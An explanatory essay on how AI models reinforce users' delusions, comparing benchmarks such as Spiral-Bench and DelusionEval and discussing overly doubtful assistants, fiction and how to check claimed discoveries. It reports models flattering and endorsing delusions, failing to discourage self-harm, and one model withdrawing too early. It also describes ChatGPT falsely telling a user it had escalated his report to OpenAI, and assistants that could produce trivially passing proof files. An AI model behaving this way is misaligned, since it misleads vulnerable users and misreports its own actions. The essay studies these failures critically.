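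The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports the benchmark's 2025 launch scores, which came from 30 conversations of 20 turns each. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet scored below GPT-4o, which surprised a researcher at OpenAI. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. All these models are now old, so the scores are more useful for showing how widely models differed in 2025 than for deciding which one to trust today.

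Moore and colleagues' DelusionEval uses messages from real people who came to harm instead of a simulated user. It gives a model the start of a real conversation, scores its next reply for 16 behaviours, and then moves to the next point in the original transcript. The table shows results for two groups of behaviours. "Delusional" covers replies that, for example, endorse the user's delusion, and the last column covers conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence.

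| Source of the replies | Delusional | Discourages harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |

The original transcripts score badly partly because the researchers chose the worst parts of them. In the last row, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed delusions less often than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever discouraged harm, so a test that counted only endorsements would have ranked it above GPT-5.4. Extra reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's results.

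The researchers found a larger effect when they added 350 earlier messages, which raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), the study behind 404 Media's report, found that a long history made some models worse and others better, so a short test can make a model look better or worse than it would in a long conversation.

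Neither kind of benchmark fully reproduces real use. In DelusionEval, a model's reply never changes what the user writes next, so the benchmark can't show whether early pushback would have prevented a spiral. In Spiral-Bench, the conversation does develop, but another language model plays the user. A model can also behave differently inside a product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared 56 conversations held through either ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface or the API, the direct connection that programmers use, and found large differences between the two. Nearly all automated tests use the API.

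A model that does well on a test of one kind of sycophancy may not do well on another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four personas of the same model, some more agreeable than others. They were about equally accurate on neutral questions. How easily a persona gave up a correct answer under pressure did not reliably predict how generously it judged the user's work.

For Dana, the biggest gap in these benchmarks is that the user is nearly always deluded, so a model that disbelieved everyone would do well. A better test would include users whose suspicions are true, make their conversations look the same at the start, and give the simulated users access to an audit or a log. It would score models on whether users ended up closer to the truth, so a general policy of agreement or doubt would not raise a model's score.

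### When the assistant doubts too much

An assistant that always disagrees is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because its answer doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. If one in five suspicions like Dana's is correct, an assistant that dismisses them all will fail the one person in five who is right and who may have the most to lose.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) studied how models responded as a user's delusions gradually got worse. Several models joined in with the delusion, and others recognised it late and inconsistently. The GPT models recognised the problem but tended to offer all the help themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead treated the user's experience as a medical matter too early and withdrew from the conversation.

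If an assistant told Dana to see a doctor because she suspects monitoring at work, she would probably think it hadn't taken her seriously, and she might look for another assistant that agreed with her. Suggesting medical help makes sense if she has stopped sleeping or believes that traffic lights send her messages. Even then, the assistant doesn't have to settle whether the company monitors its staff, because she could need help and also be right about the monitoring.

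Dana might also dismiss the assistant's doubts by saying that somebody told it to raise them. She would have a point, since companies do tell their models to push back. If an assistant would raise doubts whatever the truth was, she is entitled to give them no weight. But her objection doesn't apply to the log, which she can have someone examine without the assistant's help. An assistant that expects distrust should therefore rely as little as possible on its own authority. It should also avoid calling her distrust a sign of paranoia, because that would turn her objection into evidence against her, as Freud did with his critics, and make the assistant's own position self-sealing. It would do better to say what would raise its estimate, such as a log entry showing that someone had exported her messages.

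Another objection is that a company will lose users if its assistant's way of testing beliefs feels like an interrogation, possibly to an assistant that never tests anything. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users complained that it felt colder, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI then made it friendlier. People may find questions less annoying than being contradicted, which is one reason therapists start with questions, but researchers would have to check whether that holds for assistants.

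Constantly challenging people would also be disrespectful, since someone who mentions a worry in passing has not asked for help examining it. Dana's plans seem a better guide to when the assistant should question her belief than how odd it sounds. If she wants to move her private chats to her own phone, the assistant can explain how, since the precaution is sensible even if she is probably wrong. If she asks for help writing an email that accuses her manager, a mistake could lose her the job and harm someone else, so the assistant should first ask what the accusation is based on.

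An assistant can test a belief kindly, as long as it still gives its answer. *The Silicon Mirror* counts a reply as sycophantic if it opens with affirmation so strong that someone looking for confirmation would feel validated despite the correction that follows. "That sounds frightening" is acceptable by this standard, but "you're right to trust your instincts" probably isn't.

### Faith and fiction

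Much of what people discuss with an assistant needs no testing. Someone who asks what a psalm means wants an interpretation, and a novelist with a paranoid narrator wants the paranoia to be convincing. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may, for example, explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the user can ask about that separately.

The exemption should end when a belief includes claims about observable events and someone may be harmed by relying on them. If a man with diabetes says God has healed him and he will stop taking insulin, the assistant can urge him to measure his blood sugar and talk to his doctor before he changes anything, without disputing his faith.

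Fiction is harder to handle, because a model can mistake a sincere belief for part of a story. Moore and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model often justified its replies, in its reasoning, by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one conversation about whether AI is sentient, it wrote that it should not claim sentience in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. The messages came from people whose delusions had harmed them, so the model was wrong to assume that they were all role-playing. When it is unclear whether the user means the conversation as fiction, the model could ask. If the user says it is fiction but then wants to spend savings or contact the police because of it, the model should stop treating the conversation as fiction.

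### When someone claims a discovery

When Brooks described his mathematics to Gemini in 2025, it put the chance that he was right close to zero. It based this estimate on the type of claim, since amateurs who believe a chatbot has helped them overturn a field are almost always wrong. Most such claims are presumably still wrong, but an assistant can no longer dismiss them on that basis alone.

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, roughly, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve in the worst case as the puzzle grows. Computer scientists had based many other results on it. A user who had announced the refutation in September would have sounded a lot like Brooks. But the result came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential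 Time Refutation* (October 2026).

Someone writes every step of such a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how much they want it to be correct. If Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a formal proof and run it through a checker himself, he would have had an answer that did not rely on ChatGPT's opinion.

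A proof checker does not confirm that the formal statement means what its author thinks. An agreeable assistant could produce a file that passes because it proves something trivial or assumes the conclusion as an axiom. So the user also needs somebody who knows the field to read the statement and its assumptions, which takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

Asking another model to look for errors is a weaker check. *BrokenMath* (2025) measured how often models accepted false mathematical statements and tried to prove them. Telling a model to check the statement first reduced this but did not eliminate it. For one model, the rate fell from 55.5% to 43.7%. The researchers also had two Qwen models answer 16 times and selected among the answers by the model's stated confidence, which reduced this sycophancy by at most 6.4%.

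Some claims are even easier to test. A friend could have checked whether Brooks's method broke encryption by encrypting a short message, keeping the key and asking him to read it. Brooks would have had to agree beforehand that failure counted against the method, since ChatGPT might otherwise have explained it away. For a new drug or energy source, the equivalent test is a measurement by someone with no stake in the result.

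Any outside check the assistant suggests must also exist. After Brooks stopped believing in his discovery, he asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. It said it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and when he questioned this, it insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert. Adler describes these as false promises. An assistant should therefore suggest a check that Dana or Brooks can arrange themselves, with the result coming from someone else.
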